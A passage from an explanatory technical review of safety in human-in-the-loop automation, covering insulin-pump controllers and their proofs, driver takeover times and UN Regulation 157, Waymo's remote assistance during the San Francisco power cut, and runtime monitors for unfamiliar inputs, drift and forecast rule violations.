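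The planner was designed to keep the risk of collision below 1%, but it approximated the risk of a whole flight by the risk at its worst single moment. If ten moments each had an independent 1% risk, the total would be almost 10%. A person's positions from one moment to the next are closely related, so the true figure would be lower, though it could still be above 1%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to make up for it.

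They also assume that the person does not react to the robot. Nobody could react in the replayed walks, so the experiment tests how the method performs with an unknown spill or goal, but not with the feedback that undermined the guarantees in the previous section.

The idea would be harder to apply to insulin. The motion-capture system measured each walker's position about 235 times a second, whereas an AID user gives about five manual doses a day, so it could take days to notice that someone's habits have changed. A quadcopter with a wide forecast can also take a detour, but if a pump has to allow for almost any bolus, its only safe response is to give less insulin itself, which brings back the excessive caution of worst-case control.

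### Planning for the largest meal

A designer can assume only a limit on the size of the disturbance, without predicting what the user will do. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller and proves that it will keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, whatever the time of the meal, as long as food raises glucose no faster than a set limit. The user doesn't have to announce meals, and the controller doesn't need a model fitted to the patient.

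The controller first sets a target for how strongly insulin should be acting. This target is zero when glucose is at or below the middle of the range (125 mg/dL) and rises to its maximum at 180 mg/dL. The controller then calculates a target for insulin in the blood, and from that the pump rate. It uses fixed formulas at every step, so it needs very little computing power.

Singh and colleagues call the method model-free, but this means only that the controller needs no model of the individual patient beyond their resting glucose level. The proof still assumes that a standard three-equation model of the body has the right form and that the patient's coefficients lie within known ranges. The pump must start from a safe state and be able to deliver insulin fast enough. No sensor measures insulin in the blood, so a filter with population-average coefficients estimates it, and the proof assumes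 a limit on the filter's errors.

Several inequalities then have to hold. At 180 mg/dL, the available insulin must lower glucose faster than the largest meal can raise it. At 70, the pump has already stopped, and the body's own tendency to return to its resting glucose must outweigh the insulin still acting:

S × (resting glucose − 70) > leftover insulin action × 70

With the average S of 0.028 per minute and the main simulation's resting glucose of 80 mg/dL, the left side is 0.28 mg/dL per minute, so the leftover action must be below 0.28 ÷ 70 = 0.004 per minute. In the same equations with average coefficients, one extra unit of insulin reaches a peak action of about 0.007 after roughly 20 minutes. A user who gives a single unit by hand at the wrong moment could therefore break the condition.

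The equations contain no term for such a dose. The only human input is the meal, which is easier to allow for because it raises glucose and the controller can respond with insulin. A manual bolus lowers glucose, and the pump can only respond by stopping. Because the equations leave out manual boluses, the tube does not need the very high glucose target from the previous section's worst-case example. The proof partly covers exercise, since it still holds when sensitivity to insulin rises, provided the coefficients stay in their assumed ranges.

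In the simulations, two virtual patients ate ten unannounced meals of 25 to 70 g over three days. The second was three times as sensitive to insulin as the first. Both patients' glucose stayed in range throughout. It also did under one form of MPC, but that took over 400 times as long to compute each step. Singh and colleagues then ran 300 more simulations, varying the coefficients by up to 30%, meal times by up to an hour, and meal sizes by up to 15 or 20 g (they give both figures). Glucose stayed in range in all of them.

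These runs use the same equations as the proof, so they mainly check that the mathematics and the code agree. A more informative test used a simulator with 13 equations and six virtual patients, who ate meals of 40, 60 and 40 g in a day. Time in range averaged 93.4%, with no time below 70 mg/dL. But all six patients spent between 1% and 10% of the time above 180 mg/dL, so the guarantee's upper limit did not hold in this simulator. Singh and colleagues describe extending the proof to the larger model as an open problem. They also leave the delays of the sensor and of insulin under the skin to future work, and those delays are much of the reason glucose is hard to control.

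The meals in this test were also modest. The largest was 60 g, less than the average lunch or dinner in the study of counting errors cited earlier. The results are good for a controller that receives no announcements, but they provide little evidence about large meals.

### Advice before the decision

The user can also be a partner who receives advice. Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Personalized open world plan generation for safety-critical human centered autonomous systems*, used a large language model to write plans for AID users, each a timed series of boluses and setting changes. The language model was poor at producing safe plans by itself, but it found safe ones when a separate program simulated each plan, scored its safety and sent the score back. Further training on models of individual users improved the plans again.

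*CPS-LLM*, an earlier design by Banerjee and colleagues, shows how the parts can fit together. A neural network estimates coefficients that describe the user's body from recent glucose data, and a language model uses them to forecast glucose. A chatbot turns the forecast into a plan, and a simulator checks it. If the plan is unsafe, the user gets feedback instead of an instruction to carry it out.

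The safety of the advice thus depends on the simulator. If the estimated coefficients are wrong, perhaps because a blocked dose made the user look resistant to insulin, the simulator will approve plans using a model that doesn't match the user's body. The safety criterion in *CPS-LLM* is again less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL, which over a whole day would allow almost an hour of hypoglycaemia. Users also have to follow a safe plan for it to protect them.

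Researchers at the University of Virginia tried advice with 72 people with type 1 diabetes who used AID. Participants could test decisions on a *digital twin*, a simulation fitted to their own data. *From narratives to numbers and back*, a review of psychological research methods in diabetes, describes users replaying what-if scenarios to see how different background and bolus insulin settings would have affected their glucose. Over six months, time in range rose from 72% to 77%, a gain of about 70 minutes a day, according to the UVA Center for Diabetes Technology's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn’t Automation* (2026). HbA1c, the blood test for average glucose, fell from 6.8% to 6.6%.

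The trial was randomised, but the Center's account gives only these before-and-after figures and none for a comparison group, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from the twin and how much from extra attention or longer experience with the pump. Besides offering the what-if scenarios, the system optimised participants' settings every two weeks, as Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*. Some or all of the improvement could have come from the new settings, even if nobody learned anything from the scenarios. The group started above the usual goal of 70% in range, so the result may not apply to people who often skip boluses.

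### Accurate forecasts and wrong answers

A twin has to predict what would happen if the user acted differently, which is harder than forecasting glucose. Ibrahim and colleagues trained neural networks on the records of individual patients, 13 from Manchester and 12 from a public American dataset. They measured how well each network forecast glucose, and also raised the insulin dose in the input step by step to check whether the predicted glucose went down.

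A simple network with no built-in physiology gave the best forecasts one step ahead, with typical errors of 7 mg/dL in the Manchester group and 5 mg/dL in the American one. At one and two hours, however, all the networks did worse than a rule that just repeats the last reading. Someone who chose a twin by its forecasting error at those horizons would therefore choose this rule, which cannot represent any effect of treatment because it predicts the same glucose after 10 units of insulin as after none.

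The networks can also predict that more insulin would raise glucose, because people tend to take insulin when glucose is already rising, which is also what makes logs misleading. Ibrahim and colleagues reduced the problem by adding estimates of the insulin and carbohydrate still active in the body, and by penalising the network during training whenever it predicted that insulin would raise glucose or carbohydrate would lower it. With the penalty, predicted glucose fell as the dose increased, rather than rising as it did without the penalty.

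This check covers only the direction of the predicted effect. A twin would pass if it predicted that 2 units of insulin lower glucose by 40 mg/dL when the true effect is 100, and a user who trusted it could take far too much. The study also tested only one family of networks, which predict step by step from their own earlier predictions. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that newer designs share the weakness in forecasting, and the results do not show that the Virginia twins had either flaw. The results still matter because Boris Kovatchev, who directs the Virginia center, wants the field to move from models of metabolism to AI that learns from data.

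### Taking away the meal announcement

A *fully closed-loop* system does not ask the user about meals. This removes counting errors, forgotten entries and fake carbs, and without meal entries nobody can retrain the controller on false ones. Some systems, such as the Glycemic Safety Tube, react to rising glucose. Others try to detect the meal and dose for it. Amorim and colleagues describe a detector that filters the glucose signal, classifies the shape of the curve, and uses fuzzy logic to estimate how much carbohydrate the person has eaten. They report worse glucose control with the detector than with meal announcements, because it recognises meals late.

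An invented example shows how a short delay in giving insulin can raise peak glucose. Suppose a meal would raise glucose by 300 mg/dL and the right bolus would lower it by the same amount. Both act at a rate proportional to t·e^(−kt), with food acting fastest after 40 minutes and insulin 60 minutes after the dose. If the bolus and the meal start together at 120 mg/dL, glucose peaks at about 185. If a detector triggers the same bolus 30 minutes late, the peak is about 238. The dose is correct in both cases, so the extra 53 mg/dL comes only from the delay.

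A detector could compensate by giving more insulin, but the surplus would still be acting after the food had been absorbed. It could also react to a smaller rise in glucose, but it would then mistake more sensor errors and stress-related rises for meals. Faster-acting insulin would help with both problems.

In the hotel study by Buckingham and colleagues, people's glucose peaked much higher after the unannounced lunch, which is consistent with the example. But what full automation should be compared with depends on the user. It would probably worsen control for someone who announces every meal fairly accurately, but for a child who misses a bolus on most days, the realistic alternative to late insulin is often no bolus at all. The fixed meal sizes in the MiniMed trial are a compromise, since the user still tells the pump when a meal starts but no longer has to count carbohydrates.

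### What a monitor would still have to catch

If the proof contains a model of the user, a monitor can compare each bolus with the envelope in the certificate. Several boluses outside it in one week would show that the model no longer describes this user, even if glucose is still in range. The monitor would record only doses given through the pump, so it would miss insulin from a pen. It could also classify a bolus as normal when the user enters a meal but doesn't eat it.

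The Glycemic Safety Tube needs a check that the user's body is still within the assumed limits. If glucose keeps falling near 70 mg/dL after the pump has stopped, more insulin must be acting than the proof allows, but by then the user needs sugar immediately. A drift in estimated insulin sensitivity towards the edge of its range would be a more useful sign because it could come days earlier.

When the system recommends a plan, the monitor can test the twin's forecast for that plan. If the user follows the plan and glucose ends up 80 mg/dL away from the forecast, either the twin is wrong or something has changed in the body or the pump. If the user does something else, the same gap shows nothing about the twin, so the system has to record what the user did as well as what it recommended.

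Hidden delivery faults are a problem for all these designs. The proofs by Banerjee and colleagues and by Singh and colleagues assume that the body receives the dose the controller ordered. Full automation may make such a fault harder to find, because a blocked tube and a meal can produce the same rise in glucose, and there are no meal entries to help tell them apart. In the earlier example of the delayed dose, a meal detector could register the rise as a second meal and order more insulin.

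## How early must a warning come for an operator to act?

A monitor that finds a blocked tube is useful only if someone can still do something about it. Suppose a fault begins at time zero and causes harm after a time H if nobody acts. Six steps have to fit into that time:

detection + notification + understanding + decision + action + plant response < H

Detection lasts until the alarm goes off, and notification lasts until the person hears, sees or feels it. The person then has to understand what is wrong, decide what to do and do it. The plant response is the delay between the action and its effect, such as the time it takes a car to slow down or sugar to reach the blood.

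Because of this last delay, harm becomes unavoidable before it happens. A car that needs 60 metres to stop and is 50 metres from a wall will hit it even if the driver brakes at once. *Lead time* runs from the warning to this point of no return:

lead time = H − plant response − detection

The four human steps have to fit into the lead time.

Many alarms go off when the system violates a requirement, for example when glucose drops below 70 mg/dL. If the violation is itself the harm to be prevented, detection takes up the whole of H, and the lead time is minus the plant's response time, which is negative for any real plant. A slow sensor reduces the lead time further. An alarm at the limit can therefore help only against a later, more serious harm.

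### When glucose is falling

The glucose sensor's readings lag blood glucose by about 5 to 10 minutes. The usual advice for low glucose is to eat 15 g of fast-acting carbohydrate and check again after 15 minutes. These clinical figures are rough and vary between people.

Suppose the reading is 10 minutes old, the user takes 5 minutes to notice the alarm and decide what to do, and 2 minutes to find and eat some sugar. The sugar then needs 15 minutes to stop the fall. The total is 32 minutes. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute, it drops by 64 mg/dL in that time, so the alarm has to sound when the screen still shows 134. Someone who is asleep needs longer. If waking up adds 20 minutes, the alarm has to sound at these readings to keep glucose above 70:

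| Rate of fall (mg/dL per minute) | User awake (32 minutes) | User asleep (52 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86 | 96 |
| 1 | 102 | 122 |
| 2 | 134 | 174 |

All of these readings are inside the target range of 70 to 180. An alarm at 70 may still prevent a more dangerous fall below 54, but only if glucose is dropping slowly. At 1 mg/dL per minute, it falls from 70 to 54 in 16 minutes. The sensor delay and the time the sugar takes to work add up to 25 minutes on their own, so the lead time is −9 minutes. At half that rate of fall, the user has 7 minutes to act.

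An alarm therefore has to account for how fast glucose is falling, or use a forecast. The 30-minute forecast that Ngabonziza and colleagues describe would be slightly too short for the awake user in this example and much too short for the sleeping one. But an early alarm can be unnecessary, because glucose often falls quickly after a meal and then levels out by itself. People who get many unnecessary alarms start to ignore them.

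### Why nobody can recall a dose

The rapid-acting insulin in most pumps begins to lower glucose about 15 minutes after a dose, acts most strongly after one to two hours and continues for three to five. If its action follows the curve t·e^(−kt) from earlier sections, the share of the dose that has yet to act at time t is

(1 + kt)·e^(−kt)

If insulin activity peaks at 60 minutes, 91% of the dose's glucose-lowering effect is still to come after half an hour, 74% after one hour, 41% after two and 20% after three. In the delayed-dose example, the user had 3 surplus units, enough to lower glucose by 150 mg/dL. An hour after those units enter the body, about 110 mg/dL of that fall is still to come.

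Stopping the pump only withholds later doses. At a background rate of 1 unit an hour, the pump would have to stop for three hours to offset 3 surplus units, and the effect of withholding each unit would also take an hour to peak. This is why the algorithm in the hotel study by Buckingham and colleagues could do so little about an excessive meal bolus.

The possible remedies therefore have different deadlines. The user can cancel a correction bolus only before the pump delivers it, so a warning one minute before they press the button is far more useful than one a minute after. Sugar still works later, as long as the person is awake and can swallow. Once they can't, somebody else has to give them glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose. Low glucose also impairs thinking, so an AID user, who is in the plant as well as in the loop, may understand and decide more slowly as the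 time left to act shrinks.

High glucose usually leaves more time to act. A pump contains only rapid-acting insulin, so if delivery stops completely, the body has little insulin left after a few hours and can start to produce dangerous amounts of acid. The person's reaction time hardly matters, because most of the available time is spent finding out that a blocked tube, rather than a meal, caused the rise.

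### How long drivers take to respond

In a typical take-over experiment, a simulated car drives itself while the participant reads or watches a film. The car then asks the participant to take over, or a hazard appears, and researchers measure the time until the participant first brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 take-over studies, with 520 average take-over times from 4,556 people. Only five of the studies used a real car.

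The mean of these average takeover times was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. In studies that compared a short time budget with a long one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average when they had more time. Takeover times thus depend partly on how quickly drivers choose to respond, so a slow response when there is plenty of time doesn't prove that the driver could not have been faster.

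Other differences are harder to explain as drivers' choices. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to response time, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29. Drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer to respond than alert drivers, and drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a request with sound or vibration than to one that was only visual, though few studies tested either effect. Age had no consistent effect.

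Drivers in experiments also took over one second faster at the second request than at the first. This suggests that the averages understate takeover times in ordinary driving, where a request may come after months without one. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness or the length of the automated drive in their analysis, because many of the original papers did not record them.

An average is also the wrong number for setting a time limit. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers may have taken much longer than the mean times, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. The meta-analysis found a strong correlation (0.82) between the average time and the spread, so conditions that raise the average also tend to produce more very slow drivers.

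Suppose a group of drivers takes an average of 3 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Assume that their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. One driver in 100 then takes more than 8 seconds, and about one in 370 takes more than 10. If they all hold phones, which adds 1.33 seconds to the average, and the standard deviation grows in proportion, about one in 45 takes more than 10 seconds. That is about eight times as many drivers, although the average has risen by less than half. The exact figures depend on the assumed shape of the tail, which is hard to measure in experiments with 20 or so participants.

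A driver's first input is also only the beginning of the takeover. Someone who grabs the wheel quickly but swerves into the next lane would still have a short takeover time. In a simulator experiment published by Natasha Merat and colleagues in 2014, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after resuming control before their steering was stable. A driver who must change lanes in heavy traffic right after taking over needs more time than one on an empty, straight road, but a car does not have to warn its driver 40 seconds before every bend.

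Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier reviews that suggest limits. According to one, less than 7 seconds is not enough for a fully distracted driver, while 10 seconds seems adequate according to the other. Boeing's four-second assumption about its pilots was a similar estimate.

### The ten-second rule for automated lane keeping

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a minimum warning time of 10 seconds for cars that drive themselves in their lane on motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 km/h, while the driver does something else. When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a *transition demand*, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and it must make the warning stronger within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which normally ends with the car stopped and its hazard lights on. The car must wait at least 10 seconds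 after the demand before beginning this manoeuvre, unless the car or its automation has a severe failure.

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the car travels

36.1 × 10 = 361 metres

in those ten seconds. It then has to stop, normally without braking harder than 4 m/s². From full speed, this takes another 9 seconds and

36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 163 metres

If the driver never responds, the car travels at least 524 metres from the first signal to a standstill, unless it slows down earlier. For an event known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the regulation requires the demand to come early enough for the car to stop before the exit. At a constant 130 km/h, the demand must therefore come more than half a kilometre ahead.

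The car also has to monitor whether the driver is available, which takes time. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as eye blinks or head movements, within the last 30 seconds. A driver who falls asleep right after the car detects these signs could count as available for another 30 seconds. The car may then warn for up to 15 seconds before it issues the transition demand, which lasts at least 10 more. In the worst case, the car travels for about 55 seconds and 2 kilometres before it begins the minimum risk manoeuvre.

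This is acceptable only because the car must keep driving safely in the meantime. The ten seconds are therefore very different from the time available to a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, who is responsible for driving throughout and may get no warning. The rule also requires the car to handle sudden hazards. If it could avoid a collision only by braking at 5 m/s² or more, it must perform an emergency manoeuvre by itself. At 130 km/h, this applies to a stationary obstacle less than about 130 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in 3.6 seconds.

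Some provisions address the causes of slow or clumsy takeovers. The car has to switch off films and other distractions on its built-in screens as soon as it issues a takeover demand, but it can't do the same to a phone in the driver's hand. During a demand, it can hand over control only if the driver is holding the wheel and is either attentive or overriding the system through the steering or pedals. After the handover, it may reduce its steering support gradually so that the driver can get used to steering again.

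### One person for many cars

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A robotaxi has no driver, so when its software has low confidence in what to do, it can request help from a remote worker, who usually answers questions or suggests a route without steering the car.

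Waymo (2026), the largest robotaxi company in the United States, reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, but it is a staffing ratio and does not show how many cars one person can safely help. To work that out, one needs to know how often cars ask for help and how long each request takes. If a car asks r times an hour and each answer takes s minutes, one person can serve at most

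60 ÷ (r × s)

cars. With one request every two hours and one minute per answer, the limit would be 120 cars, and 43 cars would keep an agent busy for about 21 minutes an hour. If each car asked twice an hour instead, the same 43 cars would create 86 minutes of work every hour, and the queue would grow without end.

The true frequency is not public. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven companies questioned, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, refused to disclose it. They did give figures for *latency*, the delay in the connection. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and Waymo gave 150 for its American staff and 250 for those in the Philippines. The senator's office treats these delays as a serious risk, which they would be if someone were steering the car remotely. When a stationary car is waiting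 for advice, a quarter of a second matters much less than the time until an agent is free.

A quick answer can also be wrong. The same report describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Pushing remote workers to answer faster could shorten the queue but leave them with a poorer understanding of each situation.

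### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo acknowledges that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, which delayed answers and added to the congestion. It does not report how many requests there were or how long the cars waited.

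*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. The figures come from Waymo and do not separate cars waiting for an answer from those stuck for other reasons. The car eventually drove on in 96% of cases, which leaves up to 64 in which someone may have had to retrieve it.

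SFMTA reports that one stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests that had delayed the cars.

Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). This is compatible with the fire department's records, which identify three such incidents. SFMTA admits that its own records were not designed to measure the effect of robotaxis. It also wants stricter regulation, and Waymo has an interest in making the disruption look small.

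Staffing that is ample on a normal day can fail when many cars need help at once. If each car makes one request every two hours and each answer takes one minute, only about seven of the 829 cars would need help at any moment, and 70 agents could handle ten times as many. But this assumes that the cars run into trouble independently, which is the same mistake as treating an insulin user's doses as independent noise. If all 829 asked in the same minute and all 70 agents were free, the last car would wait 11 minutes, even if each answer still took only one minute. The wait would be longer in practice because some agents would be busy with cars in other cities.

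The requests built up over hours. The Voice of San Francisco reports from a city hearing that the cars performed fairly well until the number of checks grew in the evening. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but this did not clear the cars already in the street, and the city received most of its reports of problems between 6 and 8 p.m. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free them in a particular order rather than treat each request separately.

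Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Warning signs included an afternoon in June 2025 when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without getting an effective response. Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces requests to agents, which probably helps more than hiring a few extra agents, but the cars then have to be right more often without a human check. Extra agents also can't help a car that cannot reach them, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks.

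### Setting the limit for slow responders and busy days

A time limit has to be long enough for nearly everyone who might receive the warning. How many late responses are tolerable depends on how often warnings occur. In the invented group of drivers, one in 370 missed a ten-second limit, so a fleet with 1,000 takeovers a day would have almost three late drivers daily. This might be acceptable if the car then stops safely by itself, but not if it leaves the road.

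The steps in an operator's response tend to be slow together, because a drowsy driver takes longer to notice the alarm, to understand it and to steer. Designers therefore can't estimate the slow cases by adding up the average time for each step. Tests need to time the whole sequence, with people who are tired, distracted or asleep if the system allows them to be. For remote staff, the time allowed also has to include the wait in the queue when many cars need help for the same reason.

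Some hazards leave too little time for an operator to respond. In 8 of the 109 frontal Autopilot crashes that NHTSA timed, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for less than two seconds, which is shorter than the average takeover in the meta-analysis. Only an automatic response could have helped in those crashes. The ground-collision system on F-16 fighters is one example of how to time such a response. Hobbs and Li explain that it acts only after a human pilot would already have pulled up, so it rarely interferes with a pilot who has the situation under control.

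An insulin pump has no equivalent of an emergency brake, so it cannot wait as long to act as a system that has one. By the time a careful user would have eaten some sugar, withholding insulin works too slowly to take its place. The pump therefore has to respond before it gives a doubtful dose. For example, it can split a large correction into smaller parts, give the first, and give the rest only if glucose responds as expected.

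## What can monitors of incoming data and predicted outcomes detect?

A pump can hold back part of a doubtful dose only if something marks the dose as doubtful. A *runtime monitor*, software that checks a system while it is in use, can do this. Some monitors measure how far the current input lies from the training data. Others test whether the data have drifted over days or weeks. A third kind forecasts the next seconds or minutes and compares the forecast with a safety requirement.

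### Unfamiliar inputs

Engineers call an input *out of distribution* when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. To find such inputs among camera images, many monitors use an *autoencoder*, a neural network with an encoder that compresses the image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that list. After training on ordinary images, the network usually rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor uses the difference between an image and its rebuilt copy as a score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

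Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that this score is less reliable for images at the edge of the training data. They use the compressed list instead. In a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the list, and training pulls these towards 0 and 1. The distance from that standard is

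½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

With σ = 1, a mean of 0.2 gives a distance of 0.02, while a mean of 3 gives 4.5. A β-VAE multiplies the pull by a factor β. If β is above 1 and well chosen, some numbers in the list each change mainly with one feature of the scene, such as rain or brightness, so the monitor can also indicate what is unusual. Separating every feature this way is extremely hard with real images, so the method separates them only partially.

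Knowing the cause helps in choosing a response. In a driving simulator, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained a network to steer from camera images of two scenes. In a third scene with heavier rain, the network made steering errors and the car hit a side wall. A monitor that identified rain as the cause could have switched to a controller that uses radar or lidar (a laser scanner). The monitor would have to work fast, since such systems typically take a new reading every 50 to 100 milliseconds.

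*Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor that compares each image with a set of typical training images instead of using an autoencoder. In one example, an emergency braking network trained only on images of cars ahead misjudged a bike, and the vehicle crashed. The monitor flags the image and marks the pixels that show the rider.

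To choose the threshold, they compare the new image's score with scores from ordinary images kept out of training:

p = (1 + number of ordinary scores at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of ordinary scores)

If 4 out of 999 ordinary images score at least as high, p is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.005. An alarm at p ≤ 0.01 goes off for at most 1% of ordinary images, but at ten images a second that still allows a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Consecutive images are also nearly identical, so ten suspicious images in a row are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Yang and colleagues therefore take the harmonic mean of the p-values in a short window, which does not require independence, and apply the limit on false alarms to the whole window.

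### Gradual drift

A single odd input may just be a rare event. To detect a lasting change, a *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) test adds up small deviations until they become convincing. Take a user who normally enters 236 g of carbohydrate a day, the median at the start of Royston and colleagues' study, with an invented day-to-day standard deviation of 50 g. If x is the amount entered today, the test calculates

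new S = max(0, old S + (236 − x) ÷ 50 − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. The 0.5 makes S shrink on ordinary days, and the maximum stops good days from building up credit. If the daily amounts are independent and follow a bell curve, the results are roughly:

| Threshold | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a 50 g drop | Days to detect a 25 g drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 | 8 | 27 |
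| 5 | 940 | 10 | 38 |

The higher threshold cuts false alarms by almost two thirds, but it takes two days longer to detect the large drop and eleven days longer to detect the small one.

The choice of baseline can matter more than the threshold. In Royston and colleagues' study, carbohydrate entries fell by about 1 g a month over four years. If a test recalculated the user's normal intake every month, its baseline would fall with the entries and it might never raise an alarm. A test with a fixed baseline would detect the decline, but would also flag anyone who deliberately changed their diet.

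In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) say that a warning system for drift should alert people before the situation becomes dangerous, have guarantees that hold while data are still arriving, and give few false alarms. Their monitor works on repeated tasks, such as an aircraft taxiing down a runway. After each run, it takes one sample from that run and an older one it had set aside, and a neural network predicts which is newer. Without drift, the prediction is right half the time, however good the network is.

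The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. A correct guess multiplies it by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. These factors average 1, so without drift the score does not grow on average. Statisticians call such a process a *martingale*, and a theorem shows that an alarm set at a score of 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however many runs there are. The 1% for single images, by contrast, applies to each image separately.

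This guarantee delays the warning. Even if every guess is right, the score takes 13 runs to pass 100. If 80% are right, it takes about 26. If the network is right less than 62% of the time, the score tends to shrink, so a weak drift may go unnoticed. Accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm lowers the threshold to 20 and the minimum to 8 runs. Luo and colleagues' method can't guarantee a maximum delay, because no test can quickly tell two almost identical distributions apart.

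In a flight simulator test, the training images showed daytime, and the light then changed to evening. Over 100 trials, the new monitor raised the alarm after 14 runs on average and never missed the change. A *conformal martingale*, which builds a similar score from p-values, took 161 runs and missed the change in 34% of trials. A version of the martingale that used features from a pretrained network took 37 runs and missed the change in 1% of trials. In 300 trials without drift, the new monitor gave two false alarms.

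They also tested a floating robot that uses a camera to dock, covering a little more of the docking target with white strips after each run. The alarm came at run 21 and the robot first failed at run 30, which would have given an operator nine runs to act. They tested a single sequence of runs and designed the damage to grow steadily. Luo and colleagues do not intend the method for sudden events within a run.

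For an AID user, the natural unit of data would be a day. A monitor that needs at least 13 days could detect a growing habit of skipping snack boluses, but it would detect a two-week phase of the menstrual cycle only as the phase ended. The cycle also weakens the monitor's guarantee, which assumes that, without drift, the order of the days carries no information.

### Forecasting a violation

Drift tests and detectors of unfamiliar inputs measure how unusual the data are, not whether harm is likely. *Predictive runtime verification* addresses harm directly, with a monitor that forecasts the system's states, checks them against a formal requirement and raises an alarm if a violation is too likely.

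Engineers often write the requirement in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a language for rules about signals over time. Its main operators are "always", "eventually" and "until", each with a time interval. "Glucose stays above 70 mg/dL for the next 30 minutes" is an "always" rule. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses a more complex rule for a simulated car. If the car strays more than 1.25 from the centre of its lane, then within 5 seconds it must begin a 5-second stretch in which it stays within that distance.

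A *robustness value*, written ρ, measures by how much a signal satisfies the rule. For "always", it is the smallest margin in the interval, because a single violation breaks the rule, while "eventually" uses the largest, since the rule only has to be met once. Suppose glucose must always stay above 70 mg/dL and the next six readings are forecast to be 110, 98, 90, 86, 84 and 85. The margins are 40, 28, 20, 16, 14 and 15, so ρ is 14 mg/dL. A negative value means the forecast breaks the rule.

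The forecast may be wrong, so the monitor needs a conformal margin, like the one for pedestrians' paths. In *split conformal prediction*, the past errors come from cases that engineers kept out of the training of the forecaster. For each case they calculate

R = predicted ρ − actual ρ

which is positive when the forecast was too optimistic. With k cases and an accepted failure rate δ, they sort the values of R and take number

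(k + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

counting from the smallest. This value is the margin C. The monitor raises an alarm unless the predicted ρ is greater than C.

With 19 cases and 95% coverage, C is the largest of the 19 errors, because 20 × 0.95 = 19. If that error is 22 mg/dL, the forecast above triggers an alarm because 14 is less than 22. Actual glucose could plausibly be 22 mg/dL lower than predicted, or 62 mg/dL.

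If the new error is exchangeable with the 19 old ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so 95% of the time it does not exceed C. With 18 cases, the formula gives 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 errors. C is then infinite, so the alarm is always on. The minimum is 19 cases for 95% coverage, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%.

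These have to be separate cases, and a day's 288 glucose readings don't provide 288 of them, because forecasts made five minutes apart share most of their errors. The 95% coverage is also an average over all situations, so if a fifth of forecasts follow a meal, coverage could be 79% after meals and 99% the rest of the time.

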